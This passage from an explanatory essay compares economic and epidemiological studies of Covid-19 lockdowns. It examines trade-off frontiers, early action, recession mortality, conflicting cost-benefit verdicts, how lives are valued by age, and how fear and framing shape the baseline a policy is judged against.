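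They measured economic cost as the one-off sum, in months of a person's usual income, that would compensate that person for the economic effects of the pandemic and the policy response. They counted deaths separately, so readers don't have to put a money value on life to read the curve. The table converts their death rates into numbers of deaths, using their population of 250 million adults, and shows the extra cost of each step.

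| Lockdown | Deaths | Average economic cost | Extra cost per 100,000 further deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 825,000 | 2.3 months' income | – |
| 2 months | 575,000 | 3.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 12 months | 425,000 | 6.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 17 months | 125,000 | 7.6 months | 0.3 months |

The 3.4 months of lost income is measured against a normal year. People would have lost 2.3 months' income even without the two-month lockdown, so the lockdown added only about one month.

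A short lockdown saves many lives at a low economic cost because it keeps intensive-care units from running out of beds and gives people time to learn how to avoid infection. Extending it to a year saves few additional lives for the added cost, because hospitals have already had most of the benefit and there is still time for another wave between the end of restrictions and the arrival of a vaccine. The last five months save many lives for their cost because the lockdown then lasts until the vaccine arrives, which the model assumes will take about a year and a half.

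This shape means a compromise can be the worst choice. At any fixed value per life, at least one of the 2-month and 17-month lockdowns beats the 12-month one. If people would give up less than about 0.4 months' income to save 100,000 lives, no lockdown is the best of the four options. Between 0.4 and 0.9 months, the 2-month lockdown is best, and above 0.9 months, the 17-month one is.

The right length for a lockdown also depended on when a vaccine would arrive, which nobody knew. Vaccination in the United States began in December 2020, roughly nine months into the pandemic. If the model had used that date, a much shorter lockdown would have lasted until the vaccine. In the spring of 2020, people who agreed on the value of life could therefore reasonably have disagreed about whether another month of lockdown was worth it.

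Lockdowns are inefficient in this model. Exempting industries that involve little social contact from a two-month workplace lockdown leaves deaths at about 575,000 but lowers the average cost from 3.4 to 3.0 months' income. A 30 percent tax on restaurants, gyms and similar businesses, with the proceeds going to the people who work in them, does better still over long periods. Over 17 months, it leads to about 100,000 deaths and costs 5.0 months' income, both lower than under a lockdown of the same length.

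But the economic effects vary widely around that average. The best-off tenth of people come out slightly ahead, while the worst-off tenth lose at least ten months' income. A government would also have had to design the tax, collect it and pay out the money within weeks. Fu and colleagues accept that ordinary lockdowns can be imposed and take effect quickly, and call them sensible at the start of an unexpected epidemic.

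### Acting early

Hondou (2022), in *Timely pandemic countermeasures reduce both health damage and economic loss*, proves mathematically that some delays make both outcomes worse. Hondou, a physicist at Tohoku University in Japan, makes four assumptions:

- Infections grow or shrink exponentially at a rate that depends on the reproduction number, R.
- The cost of restrictions at any moment depends only on R, and each further reduction in R costs at least as much as the one before, because governments use the cheapest measures first.
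- Medical costs never fall when infections rise.
- The total cost is the cost of restrictions plus medical costs.

Suppose R is 3 without restrictions. One government holds it at 2 for the whole period. Another does nothing for the first half, so it has to hold R at 1 for the second half to average 2 as well and finish with the same number of infected people. But lowering R from 2 to 1 costs more than lowering it from 3 to 2, so the second government saves less in the first half than the extra it spends in the second. Under Hondou's illustrative cost formula, its restrictions cost twice as much overall. It also has more infected people at every point between the start and the finish, so its medical costs are higher.

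The result applies only to governments that will end up at the same level of infection. It doesn't establish what that level should be, or whether early and severe measures are better than steady and moderate ones. Hondou says the second question depends on the relative weight of medical and economic costs. The assumption about rising costs can also fail. A school is either open or closed, and if restrictions come in such large blocks, a steady middle course may not exist. The proof also leaves out the caution people adopt on their own as infections rise. It is a good argument against waiting until hospitals are nearly full if the government intends to act then anyway, but it is not evidence that the economic benefits of restrictions cover their costs.

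### New York

Pangallo and colleagues (2023) tested early action, closures and fear together in *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the final version of their paper. They simulated the first wave in the New York metropolitan area with 416,442 artificial people, whose ages, incomes and jobs matched those of the real population. They used mobile-phone records to determine where these people met. In the model, the epidemic and the economy affect each other. When reported deaths rise, households spend less in customer-facing industries such as restaurants and transport. Those industries then lay off workers, who have fewer contacts as a result.

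With fear at the level the researchers had fitted to the data, closing all non-essential businesses reduced deaths by 35 percent and raised unemployment by 64 percent, compared with leaving everything open. (These are relative changes, so unemployment of 10 percent would become 16.4 percent.) With the closures in place, making people ten times as afraid had a similar effect, cutting deaths by half and raising unemployment by 40 percent. Voluntary caution therefore also involves a trade-off, which a government cannot avoid by leaving the choice to the public.

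Some people argued in 2020 that individuals would manage this trade-off better than governments, because the old would take care while the young kept working and spending. The researchers tested this idea by making fear proportional to each age group's risk of death. With everything open, deaths fell by only 6 percent and unemployment by 5 percent. Older people in the model reacted to reported deaths, so they cut their contacts sharply only after infections had peaked. They also could not avoid catching the virus from their families.

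Which businesses closed mattered much more. Closing only customer-facing businesses, and leaving factories and building sites open, led to 4 percent more deaths but 36 percent less unemployment than closing everything non-essential. Other figures in the paper imply about 11 percent more deaths and 26 percent less unemployment. On either set of figures, closing the factories and building sites as well put many people out of work and prevented few deaths.

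The results on timing show that early action protects both lives and jobs, as the false-choice argument claims, if people are afraid enough. At the fitted level of fear, starting two weeks later increased deaths by 50 percent but lowered unemployment by 2 percent. When people were ten times as afraid, the same delay increased deaths by 46 percent and unemployment by 12 percent, because people stopped spending as deaths rose. The researchers could not establish how afraid New Yorkers would have been without restrictions.

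Low-income workers faced the sharpest trade-off in New York. Many of them worked face to face with customers, so closures and fear of the virus caused more job losses but also prevented more infections among them than among high earners. In the simulation of what actually happened, unemployment was above 20 percent in poorer areas such as the Bronx, compared with around 15 percent in Manhattan.

Fu and colleagues found instead that households in the middle of the earnings distribution lost the most, but they measured losses in economic welfare, including government payments, while the New York researchers counted jobs and left out the federal stimulus. The poorest American households get much of their income from the government, and in the frontier model that income continued. With the stimulus of spring 2020 added, the poorest third were economically better off under a two-month lockdown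 than with no lockdown and no stimulus. Waiters and cooks lost heavily with or without a lockdown, but for electricians, plumbers and others whose work needs little contact with customers, the lockdown increased the fall in earnings from 12 percent to 35 percent.

### What "the economy" stands for

These studies measure economic harm in different ways. Born and colleagues measured the effect of restrictions on Sweden's GDP, the New York researchers used unemployment, and the American frontier is expressed in months of income. The choice of measure affects how steep the trade-off looks. In New York, employment fell further than GDP because the businesses that closed produced less per worker than those that stayed open, so a lockdown appears to do more harm when measured by jobs than by output.

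Besley and Stern point out that the economy is a means to other ends. It lets people earn a living and buy what they need, and it pays for public services. In 2020 governments partly protected household incomes from the large fall in output. In Britain, around 9 million workers eventually received wages through the furlough scheme. The government borrowed most of the money, so future taxpayers will bear some of the cost.

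When a school closes, the lost learning hardly affects that year's GDP, although children who learn less may earn less as adults. That year's GDP also leaves out effects on future health. A country that becomes permanently poorer will have less to spend on hospitals, and poorer people tend to die younger. If "the economy" includes these effects, part of the choice between health and the economy is a choice between the health of different people at different times.

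### Do recessions kill?

President Trump predicted in March 2020 that a long shutdown would lead to thousands of suicides. Other critics of lockdown claimed more broadly that the recession would kill more people than the virus. This sounds plausible because there is evidence that people who lose long-held jobs die at higher rates. If losing a job raises the risk of death, a recession that puts millions out of work should kill many people.

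The best recent evidence from the United States suggests that the recession of 2007 to 2009 reduced deaths. *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compares places that the recession hit hard with those it hit lightly, across 741 local labour markets. For each percentage point that local unemployment rose, the death rate fell by 0.5 percent. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies 2.3 percent fewer deaths a year. The reduction lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are less precise. Deaths from heart disease, road accidents and suicide all fell, and no cause of death showed a statistically significant increase. The paper also reports a survey of more than 300 experts, half of whom had expected the recession to increase deaths, while 27 percent had expected a decrease.

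About three-quarters of the deaths avoided were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had jobs. They benefited from changes around them, especially cleaner air, which accounts for at least a fifth of the fall in deaths and possibly all of it. The result can therefore be consistent with the evidence on job loss, because the risk of death can rise for workers who lose their jobs while it falls for a much larger number of older people.

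There are two reasons not to conclude that recessions always improve survival. First, Finkelstein and colleagues compared places within one country, so they could not detect harm that the recession did everywhere, such as the effects of the stock-market crash. The border comparison of American shops has the same weakness. Second, Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years in which small recessions were associated with fewer deaths but large ones with more.

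The result is even harder to apply to a pandemic, because in 2020, unlike in 2008, many patients could not see a doctor or were afraid to. *The impact of the pandemic on non-COVID-19 causes of death* (2025) found that American death rates from nearly every other cause rose in 2020 and 2021. *Non-COVID-19 deaths in times of pandemic* (Silverio-Murillo, Balmori de la Miyar and Martínez-Alfaro, 2022) found that in Mexico deaths from heart attacks rose by 41 percent and deaths from diabetes by 37 percent, while road deaths fell by 9 percent. The increases were in diseases that need a lot of medical care, so disrupted care is a more likely explanation than lost income, though some of these people may have had undiagnosed Covid-19.

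The most specific prediction concerned suicides, which fell in the United States and did not measurably change in Mexico. But other violent and accidental deaths did not follow the pattern of 2008. *Initial economic damage from the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* (2020) found that American deaths from accidents, homicides and suicides together were well below trend in April 2020. For April to December as a whole, *The US Midlife Mortality Crisis Continues* (Glei, 2021) found more deaths than expected from external causes, which include accidents and violence.

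None of this rules out the benefit that Finkelstein and colleagues found. Average American unemployment was about 4.4 points higher in 2020 than in 2019. If each point lowers mortality by 0.5 percent, that would mean roughly 60,000 fewer deaths a year. The country had about a million excess deaths over 2020 and 2021, so an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed. But an analyst should not credit lockdowns with saving those 60,000 lives, because the pandemic differed so much from 2008 and because lockdowns caused only part of the unemployment. An analyst has even less reason to add a large number of recession deaths to the harms of lockdown. Deaths from missed medical care are a more serious concern, but they too need to be compared with what would have happened without a lockdown, since overwhelmed hospitals also turn patients away.

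### Why charts of countries cannot settle it

In 2020 people often tried to answer this question with a chart that plotted each country's Covid-19 deaths against its loss of GDP. Peru, Spain and Britain had many deaths and very large falls in output, while South Korea and Taiwan had few deaths and small falls or none. The chart seemed to show that countries which protected health also protected the economy, so there was no trade-off.

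The pattern would look the same if every country faced a trade-off. Suppose the virus reaches two countries of equal size, and each can choose light or strict rules:

| Country | Rules | Deaths | GDP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few early infections | Light | 2,000 | 3% |
| Few early infections | Strict | 1,000 | 5% |
| Many early infections | Light | 40,000 | 8% |
| Many early infections | Strict | 20,000 | 11% |

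Strict rules save lives and reduce output in both countries. But whichever rules each country chooses, the one with more deaths also has the larger economic loss. The chart would show only one point for each country, and a line through the two points would reflect how widely the virus had spread in each before anyone acted.

Other differences between countries have the same effect. A capable government may be better at both tracing infections and supporting businesses, and Besley and Stern note that richer countries generally had healthier citizens long before Covid-19. Spain relied heavily on tourists, who would have stayed away under almost any Spanish policy. Economic losses also spread further than deaths. *Initial economic damage from the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* reports that even within the United States, the early damage reached many more places and age groups than the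 early deaths did. A region can therefore lose much of its output while hardly anyone there dies, regardless of its own rules.

The charts show that South Korea and Taiwan kept deaths low without a deep recession, so limiting deaths doesn't always require one. But the charts can't show whether Spain or Britain could have done the same in March 2020, when the virus was already widespread there.

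## Why did cost-benefit studies reach opposite verdicts?

Two analyses of broadly the same Australian policy reached opposite verdicts. In a 2020 article in The Conversation, *The costs of the shutdown are overestimated*, the economists Richard Holden and Bruce Preston calculated that the shutdown was worth about twelve times what it cost. Lally (2022), in *A cost–benefit analysis of COVID-19 lockdowns in Australia*, concluded that each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) the lockdowns saved cost at least eleven times the A$100,000 that Australians generally use as the limit for health spending.

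To compare lives with lost output, researchers need to know how many people would have died without the policy, how much the country would have produced without it, and what a life is worth in money. Researchers chose these numbers differently. David Miles, Mike Stedman and Adrian Heald assessed the British lockdown for VoxEU in June 2020. The economist John Quiggin compared Australia's response with having neither restrictions nor economic support. *A benefit–cost analysis of different response scenarios to COVID‐19* (Cook, Fraser and McKirdy, 2021) compared suppressing the virus in Western Australia with aiming for herd immunity by letting it spread among less vulnerable people while isolating the rest.

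*Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Irons and Raftery, 2025) modelled the restrictions in each American state. *A cost-benefit assessment of covid-19 strategies* (Bjertnæs, Holmøy and Hammersland, 2026) compared Norway's results with those of countries that chose other strategies.

| Study | Baseline for deaths | Baseline for economic loss | Value placed on life | Verdict |
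|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, Stedman and Heald, UK | Nobody changes their behaviour | Voluntary caution, causing a third of the loss | £30,000 per QALY | Three months of lockdown cost too much |
| Holden and Preston, Australia | The virus spreads until herd immunity | Voluntary caution, causing half of the loss | A$4.9m per death | Shutdown well worth its cost |
| Lally, Australia | Milder measures | Milder measures | A$100,000 per QALY | Lockdown cost far too much |
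| Cook and colleagues, Western Australia | No government restrictions | A normal year | About A$422,500 per death | Suppression and herd immunity both cost too much |
| Quiggin, Australia | Voluntary caution only | Voluntary caution, with no economic support | None needed | The government's response was better |
| Irons and Raftery, US | Voluntary caution only | Voluntary caution only | $4.47m per death | Restrictions worthwhile, except school closures |
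| Bjertnæs and colleagues, Norway | Results in other countries | Results in other countries | NOK 0.7m per life year | Norway's strategy worse than Sweden's, better than Britain's |

*Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of lockdown, six of which rated some alternative better. But the alternatives ranged from milder restrictions to paid sick leave, so the six results do not corroborate one another, and counting verdicts would not settle the disagreement.

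### The British calculation

Miles, Stedman and Heald started from the Imperial team's unmitigated scenario, rounded to 500,000 deaths, and subtracted the 60,000 excess deaths that had occurred. That left 440,000 deaths averted. They assumed that each of these people would otherwise have lost ten QALYs, and valued a QALY at £30,000, the top of the range the NHS then used:

440,000 × 10 × £30,000 = £132bn

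The cost estimate used official forecasts that Britain would lose 13 to 14 percent of a year's GDP and attributed two thirds of this loss, about £200bn, to the lockdown. On these figures, the lockdown's cost exceeded its benefits by £68bn.

The calculation deliberately uses mixed baselines. Miles and his colleagues assumed that nobody would have changed their behaviour without a lockdown. They called this "wildly unlikely", but assumed it to give lockdown every advantage. If a policy fails even when an analyst exaggerates its benefits, the case against it is strong.

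That reasoning requires the other assumptions to favour lockdown too, and two of them do not. The value of £30,000 is less than half the government's £70,000. A two-thirds share of the economic loss is larger than the estimates from Goolsbee and Syverson, Gupta and others, which range from 10 to 60 percent. In lockdown's favour, Miles and his colleagues left out the damage to education, any loss of GDP after 2020, and the harm from missed medical care. Referrals for cancer investigations were down 70 percent in April 2020.

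The next table keeps the cost at £200bn and changes the other two numbers. The last column uses a VSL of $3 million, the OECD's central figure, which was worth about £2.4m at the time.

| Deaths averted | Benefit at £30,000 per QALY | Benefit at £70,000 per QALY | Benefit at £2.4m per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | £132bn | £308bn | £1,056bn |
| 100,000 | £30bn | £70bn | £240bn |
| 20,000 | £6bn | £14bn | £48bn |

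Replacing the QALY threshold with a VSL changes the published result from a loss of £68bn to a gain of £856bn, whereas reducing the deaths averted to 100,000 only increases the loss. At £30,000 per QALY, the lockdown would have had to avert 667,000 deaths to be worth £200bn, which is more than the number who die in the whole unmitigated scenario. The choice of threshold therefore determined the verdict, whatever the estimated death toll.

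Judged by the value of a statistical life (VSL), the lockdown was worth its cost only if it averted more than about 83,000 deaths. Hargreaves Heap, Koop and colleagues (2020), in *Valuating health vs wealth*, assumed that it averted 100,000 and reduced GDP by 10 percent. That came to about £2m per life, so they judged the lockdown worth its cost.

Miles and his colleagues wrote that the lockdown would probably fail a cost-benefit test even at three times the NHS figure. At that value, averting 440,000 deaths would bring a benefit of £396bn, and the lockdown would pass easily. It would fail only if it averted fewer than about 222,000 deaths, so their conclusion at that value depends on the baseline.

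An analyst who changes the baseline for deaths has to change it for costs too. Compared with the unmitigated scenario, all the precautions together averted 440,000 deaths and cost up to £300bn, or about £68,000 per QALY. Compared with voluntary caution, a lockdown that caused a fifth of the economic loss and averted 100,000 deaths cost about £60,000 per QALY. Both results fall between the NHS threshold and the government's £70,000. But if the lockdown averted only 20,000 deaths, it cost about £3m per death averted, which exceeds even the OECD's VSL.

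Hospital capacity matters too. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* puts the benefit of lockdown in Spain at 14 percent of a year's GDP if hospitals could have treated everyone who needed a bed, and at 70 percent if they could not.

### Four answers for Australia

Holden and Preston assumed that without a shutdown 90 percent of Australians would catch the virus and 1 percent of those would die, which gives 225,000 deaths. They valued each life at A$4.9m and so estimated that the shutdown saved A$1.1 trillion. They expected the recession to cost A$180bn and attributed half of that to the shutdown, because people had begun to avoid flights and restaurants before the government told them to. This voluntary caution would also have prevented some infections, but they left it out when they estimated the deaths.

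Lally objected to death tolls of this kind for that reason, and estimated the toll under milder measures using data from other countries. He looked at 33 European countries up to the end of 2020 and found no statistically significant link between the strictness of their rules and their death rates. He therefore treated Europe as a whole as an example of milder measures. After adjusting for population density and the date of the first death, he estimated that Australia would have had 699 deaths per million people by then, or 211 based on data from the Americas. The actual figure was 35, so he accepted that Australia's lockdowns had saved lives. His final range was 11,500 to 40,000 additional deaths under milder measures.

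Finding no significant link does not show that the restrictions had no effect, since governments often imposed strict rules where the virus was already widespread, which could hide a benefit. Lally tested for this and found no sign of it, but his sample had only 33 countries, and his equation explained 29 percent of the variation in their death rates. If Europe's restrictions did save lives, Australia would have had more deaths without a lockdown than he estimated.

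Combining the two studies shows which of their disagreements matters more. The table counts each death as a loss of either A$4.9m or A$1m. The lower figure is the value of ten QALYs at Lally's threshold.

| Value of a death averted | 225,000 deaths averted | 11,500 to 40,000 deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| A$4.9m | A$1,103bn | A$56bn to A$196bn |
| A$1m | A$225bn | A$12bn to A$40bn |

If the shutdown cost A$90bn, as Holden and Preston estimate, and averted 225,000 deaths, its benefits exceed its cost at either value of life. With Lally's estimates, the benefits fall short at the lower value, and at the higher value they exceed the cost only if the shutdown averted more than about 18,000 deaths. The assumed number of deaths without a shutdown therefore affects the result more than the value of life does, whereas in the British case the value of life matters more.

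Quiggin's estimate of deaths was close to Lally's. He supposed that with open borders and no restrictions, 8 percent of Australians would catch the virus in the first year and 1.5 percent of those would die, or about 30,000 people. Yet he reached the opposite verdict because he thought Australia would have gained nothing economically by staying open, so there was no need to put a price on the lives saved by restrictions.

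Quiggin's economic conclusion depends on an unusual baseline, which removes both the restrictions and the government's economic support, including the JobKeeper wage subsidy. He expected activity to fall less at first under this baseline, but business failures and unemployment would then largely cancel out the gain. The first reader to comment on his blog objected that a government would have supported the economy in any recession, whether fear or government orders had caused it. This is a good objection to using the result to judge restrictions alone, since Quiggin judged restrictions and support as a package. He had stated his baseline openly, which helped the reader identify the problem quickly, and had invited critics of lockdown to propose another.

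Cook and colleagues measured the benefits of suppression and herd immunity in Western Australia against doing nothing. They valued suppression at A$9.2bn, or 3.5 percent of the state's annual output, and herd immunity at A$4.3bn, or 1.6 percent. For the costs, they used early forecasts of the total fall in GDP in the European Union and in Sweden, with midpoints of 8.5 and 5.35 percent, so the estimated costs of both strategies exceeded their benefits.

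Those forecasts measure the loss against a normal year, so they include output that the state would have lost even if it had done nothing. If doing nothing had cost as much as Sweden was expected to lose, suppression would have cost only 3.15 percent more and would have passed the cost-benefit test. A higher value of life could also have reversed the result. The study's sensitivity tests imply that suppression averted about 6,000 deaths. Valuing each averted death at A$4.9m instead of A$422,500 raises the benefit of suppression to about A$36bn, or 14 percent of the state's output.

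### Allen's review

In *Covid Lockdown Cost/Benefits* (2021), Douglas Allen, an economist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, reviewed more than 95 studies and argued that many of the early ones had assumptions that favoured lockdown.

His first charge was that researchers had assumed people's behaviour would stay fixed. He cited the economist Andrew Atkeson, who ran a standard epidemic model of the United States and got a peak of 30,000 deaths a day, about twelve times the actual number. When Atkeson let people in the model become more careful as the danger grew, the model followed actual deaths closely. This charge is sound, and it applies to Holden and Preston.

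Allen's second charge was that researchers had compared unlike quantities. A study that values lives with the VSL and measures the harm of lockdown by GDP counts pleasures such as the company of friends in the value of a life but leaves their loss out of the harm of lockdown. Allen added that using GDP for both would be consistent but absurd, because most of the people who died had retired, so a lockdown would have almost no benefits by that measure.

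He was less careful about the Imperial report. He treated its unmitigated scenario as a forecast and wrongly said that the report used the same fatality rate for all ages.

To avoid comparing unlike quantities, Allen measured the cost of lockdown in years of life, using a method from the economist Bryan Caplan. He supposed that the average Canadian would give up two months of life to escape a year of lockdown, which comes to about 6.3 million years across the whole population. He compared this cost with two extreme estimates of the years of life that lockdown had saved. The cost was 3.6 times the benefit if lockdown had prevented something like the unmitigated scenario, and 282 times the benefit if it had barely reduced deaths.

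The two months are an assumption, and the ratios are proportional to it. If Canadians would have given up only 17 days, the lower ratio would be 1. People may also find it easy to say they would give up two months, because they imagine losing them in frail old age.

More seriously, Allen attributed the whole loss of normal life to lockdown. In Econlib, Caplan writes about the cost of "COVID prevention", which includes the precautions of people who, in his view, overreacted voluntarily. The relevant question is what Canadians would have given up to spend a year in the pandemic without a lockdown instead of a year with one.

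Allen's lower ratio at least uses a single baseline, comparing all the disruption with all the deaths that caution and orders together might have prevented. The ratio of 282 is inconsistent because it is based on the assumption that orders added little to what people were already doing, yet it includes all the disruption as an effect of the orders. If orders caused a tenth of the disruption, the ratio falls to 28. Lockdown would still fail badly, but only if the two-month figure is right and lockdown saved so few lives.

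### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Irons and Raftery modelled Americans as taking more care when infections and deaths rose in their own state, rather than assuming fixed behaviour. They estimate that 1.24 million people would have died in 2020 without restrictions and that about 375,000 actually did, so restrictions averted some 860,000 deaths. Including the value of the lives lost, the pandemic cost $4.6 trillion with the restrictions that states adopted and would have cost $6.9 trillion without them.

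School closures were the exception. They saved about 77,000 lives but cost $2 trillion in lost learning, or about $26m per death averted. That exceeds even $10.63m, the higher of the two values per death that Irons and Raftery tested, so the dispute over the value of life does not change the verdict on school closures.

The verdict on the other restrictions is less certain. Irons and Raftery estimated that restrictions at full strength halved the spread of the virus, while fear reduced it by only 11 percent. But they measured fear by the previous week's infections and deaths in the same state, so their estimate for a state's restrictions could include the effect of alarm that had spread across the whole country. By their figures, the restrictions as a whole would have cost more than they were worth if they had averted fewer than roughly 400,000 deaths.

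The Norwegian study shows the effect of the comparator most clearly. Bjertnæs and colleagues estimated how much better or worse off Norway would have been with another country's strategy, in billions of kroner:

| Strategy Norway could have followed | Net gain at NOK 0.7m per life year | Net gain at NOK 1.4m per life year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's | 128.5 | 114.9 |
| Britain's | −753.6 | −818.0 |
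| New Zealand's | 197.9 | 253.9 |
| Taiwan's | 907.6 | 924.5 |

Doubling the value of a life year leaves every verdict unchanged. Using Britain instead of Sweden as the comparison country reverses the verdict, although the study treats both as countries that let the virus spread gradually. With Sweden as the comparison, a life year would have to be worth about NOK 7.3m, ten times the lower of the two values tested, to reverse the verdict without any other change.

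Nearly all of these differences come from GDP. Excluding GDP, following Sweden would have left Norway about NOK 5bn worse off. Bjertnæs and colleagues acknowledge that Brexit hurt British output and that a semiconductor boom helped Taiwan, so the figures for these two countries are weak evidence of how their strategies would have affected Norway.

New Zealand looks good in this table, but Lally (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Covid-19 Lockdowns in New Zealand*, found that each QALY its lockdowns saved cost at least 13 times the usual threshold. Lally compared the lockdowns with milder measures in New Zealand, which would have led to an estimated 1,750 to 4,600 more deaths. Bjertnæs and colleagues compared New Zealand with Norway, and measured each country's output against its own earlier trend. New Zealand could have done better than Norway even if its lockdowns cost a lot for each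 additional life they saved.

### The value of older lives

Preventing the death of an 85-year-old is worth as much as preventing that of a child if every death counts equally, but far less if every year of life does. People defend both positions as equal treatment. Lally argues that counting QALYs is fair because it treats a year of healthy life the same whoever gains it. Someone who applies the same VSL to everybody can reply that this treats people the same, however long they have left to live.

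The value placed on a life can reverse a study's verdict even when the baseline stays the same. Allen's example is a May 2020 study by Linda Thunström and colleagues, which estimated that social distancing would save 1.24 million American lives. At $10m per life, the benefits exceeded the costs by $5.16 trillion. When Allen kept the deaths and lost output the same but used values that fall with age, averaging about $4.5m, the gain became a loss of $1.66 trillion.

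Economists disagree on how steeply the value of a life should fall with age. In the estimates Allen reproduces, a child's life is worth seven times that of someone over 85. *What vaccination rate(s) minimize total societal costs after ’opening up’ to COVID-19?* uses A$5m for Australians under 60 and reduces it steadily to A$500,000 at 90. Cook and colleagues also assumed a steady decline, but warned that the value may instead peak in middle age and be low in youth and old age.

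Researchers also disagree about how many years of life each victim lost. Miles and his colleagues used ten and thought this generous, because many victims were already ill. A Scottish study, quoted by one of Quiggin's readers, allowed for existing illnesses and still found 13 years for men and 11 for women. Bjertnæs and colleagues used six for additional deaths late in the pandemic, because Norwegians who died of Covid-19 in 2022 were on average over 85.

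Even when researchers agree on how many years of life a policy saved, they still have to put a price on each year. Miles and his colleagues defended £30,000 because the NHS uses that figure for cancer, heart disease and dementia. Some economists had suggested a value 25 times as high. Miles and his colleagues argued that, at that value, Britain ought to spend a huge share of its GDP on health, and they asked why neither voters nor private patients had ever chosen to spend that much. Their argument is strong against a value of £750,000 per year, but much weaker against £70,000.

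Critics reply in The Conversation that the NHS threshold is a rule for dividing up a health budget, not a measure of what a year of life is worth to society. Even for that purpose, it rests on convention. One estimate puts the correct threshold as low as £12,936, while a special fund for cancer drugs has implicitly applied one of up to £220,000.

Under the threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the NHS should reject a treatment if the same money would buy more health elsewhere in the service. At that rate, £200bn spent on treatments would have bought 6.7 million QALYs, more than the 4.4 million that Miles and his colleagues credited to lockdown. But the government could not have cancelled the lockdown and spent £200bn on extra treatments that spring, because most of the money was output that businesses never produced and the NHS could not have expanded so quickly. The government's figure of £70,000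 is therefore a better guide to whether the lockdown was worth its cost, while the lower threshold is useful for choosing between ways of spending a health budget.

The gap between the methods also appears in studies of vaccines. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* values the benefits of vaccination at $64.3 trillion with the VSL and $6.43 trillion with QALYs. Vaccines were cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test with either method, but the costs and benefits of lockdowns were often close enough that the verdict depended on the method. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* puts the cost of lockdowns in Israel at between $3.1m and $10.6m for each death averted. That whole range passes at the American government's VSL for 2020, $11.6m, but only the lower end passes at the $4.47m that Irons and Raftery used.

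In the spring of 2020, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues offered people in Britain and the United States a series of choices between saving more lives and keeping average household income higher, and noted when each person switched from lives to income. The answers implied a value of roughly £24m per life, about ten times the usual figure. At that value, the British lockdown would have needed to avert only about 8,000 deaths to be worth £200bn. But people gave these answers at the peak of the first wave, and the researchers expected them to put more weight on income as their losses grew.

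## How does fear choose the comparison?

Fear can raise the value people put on a life, and may have done so in Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' survey. It can also change what people compare a policy with, and they may not notice the change.

### From a frightening outcome to a baseline

A frightening outcome comes easily to mind, people stop asking how likely it is, and they then judge every policy against it.

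The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the example of earthquake insurance. The share of people who have it rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade. In March 2020 people had just seen overwhelmed Italian hospitals on television, and many remembered the financial crisis of 2008 or had grown up with stories of the Great Depression.

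Unrelated memories may also affect how people judge a risk. The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in May 2020 and found that older people saw less danger to their own health from Covid-19 than younger people did, although the real danger rises steeply with age. They later proposed that people judge a new risk by recalling similar experiences and using them to imagine what might happen. People who had been through other health troubles tended to be more pessimistic about Covid-19, though they could have learned little from those troubles about how deadly the virus was.

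Sunstein, an American legal scholar, calls the next step "probability neglect," in which people with strong emotions focus on a bad outcome and think too little about how likely it is. In a Bloomberg Opinion column he describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. People would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of one. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. So a 99-fold rise in probability raised the price by less than half for the shock and eighteenfold for the money. Sunstein claims only that probability affects frightened people much less than it should, not that they ignore it altogether.

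When people ignore the probability of a frightening outcome, they can end up using that outcome as the baseline. Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention people who drive because they are afraid to fly. These people compare the drive with a plane crash, when they should compare it with an ordinary flight, which is safer than driving.

In 2020, fear could shape the comparison on either side. Someone who pictured mass death would think almost any order justified, and someone who pictured economic collapse would think the same about lifting it. On 22 March, James Bullard, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said that American unemployment could reach 30 percent; it peaked at just under 15 percent in April. The day after Bullard's statement, President Trump said he would give the shutdown only a little more time (Dinan, 2020, *Coronavirus crisis approaches tipping point*).

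The invented country shows how much this matters. As before, the total cost is the lost output plus £700,000 for each death. Suppose the choice is between a lockdown and a voluntary response, and people fear that either could end in disaster. Without a lockdown, the public might fail to take precautions, leading to the unmitigated epidemic at a total cost of £62bn. With a lockdown, the economy might collapse and lose 30 percent of GDP instead of 9 percent, bringing the total cost to £97bn.

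| What the person assumes | Cost without lockdown | Cost with lockdown | Net gain from lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disaster happens | £35.5bn | £34bn | £1.5bn |
| Mass death without lockdown | £62bn | £34bn | £28bn |
| Economic collapse with lockdown | £35.5bn | £97bn | −£61.5bn |
| Each disaster has a 1 in 20 chance | £36.8bn | £37.2bn | −£0.3bn |

Treating either disaster as certain makes a close decision look obvious. But ignoring both disasters would also be a mistake, because even a 1 in 20 chance of each is enough to reverse the decision.

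### The disease problem

People's choices can also change when only the wording changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
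- Program B: there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Other people had the same choice in different words:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. On average, all four lead to 400 deaths. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose the certain option, A, while 78 percent of the second group chose the gamble, D.

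The two versions use different baselines. "200 people will be saved" compares the result with an epidemic that kills all 600, as in an unmitigated scenario, while "400 people will die" compares it with a normal year in which the disease kills nobody. As in the invented country, changing the baseline should not change which option is better. Some psychologists defend the people who switched, arguing that "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200".

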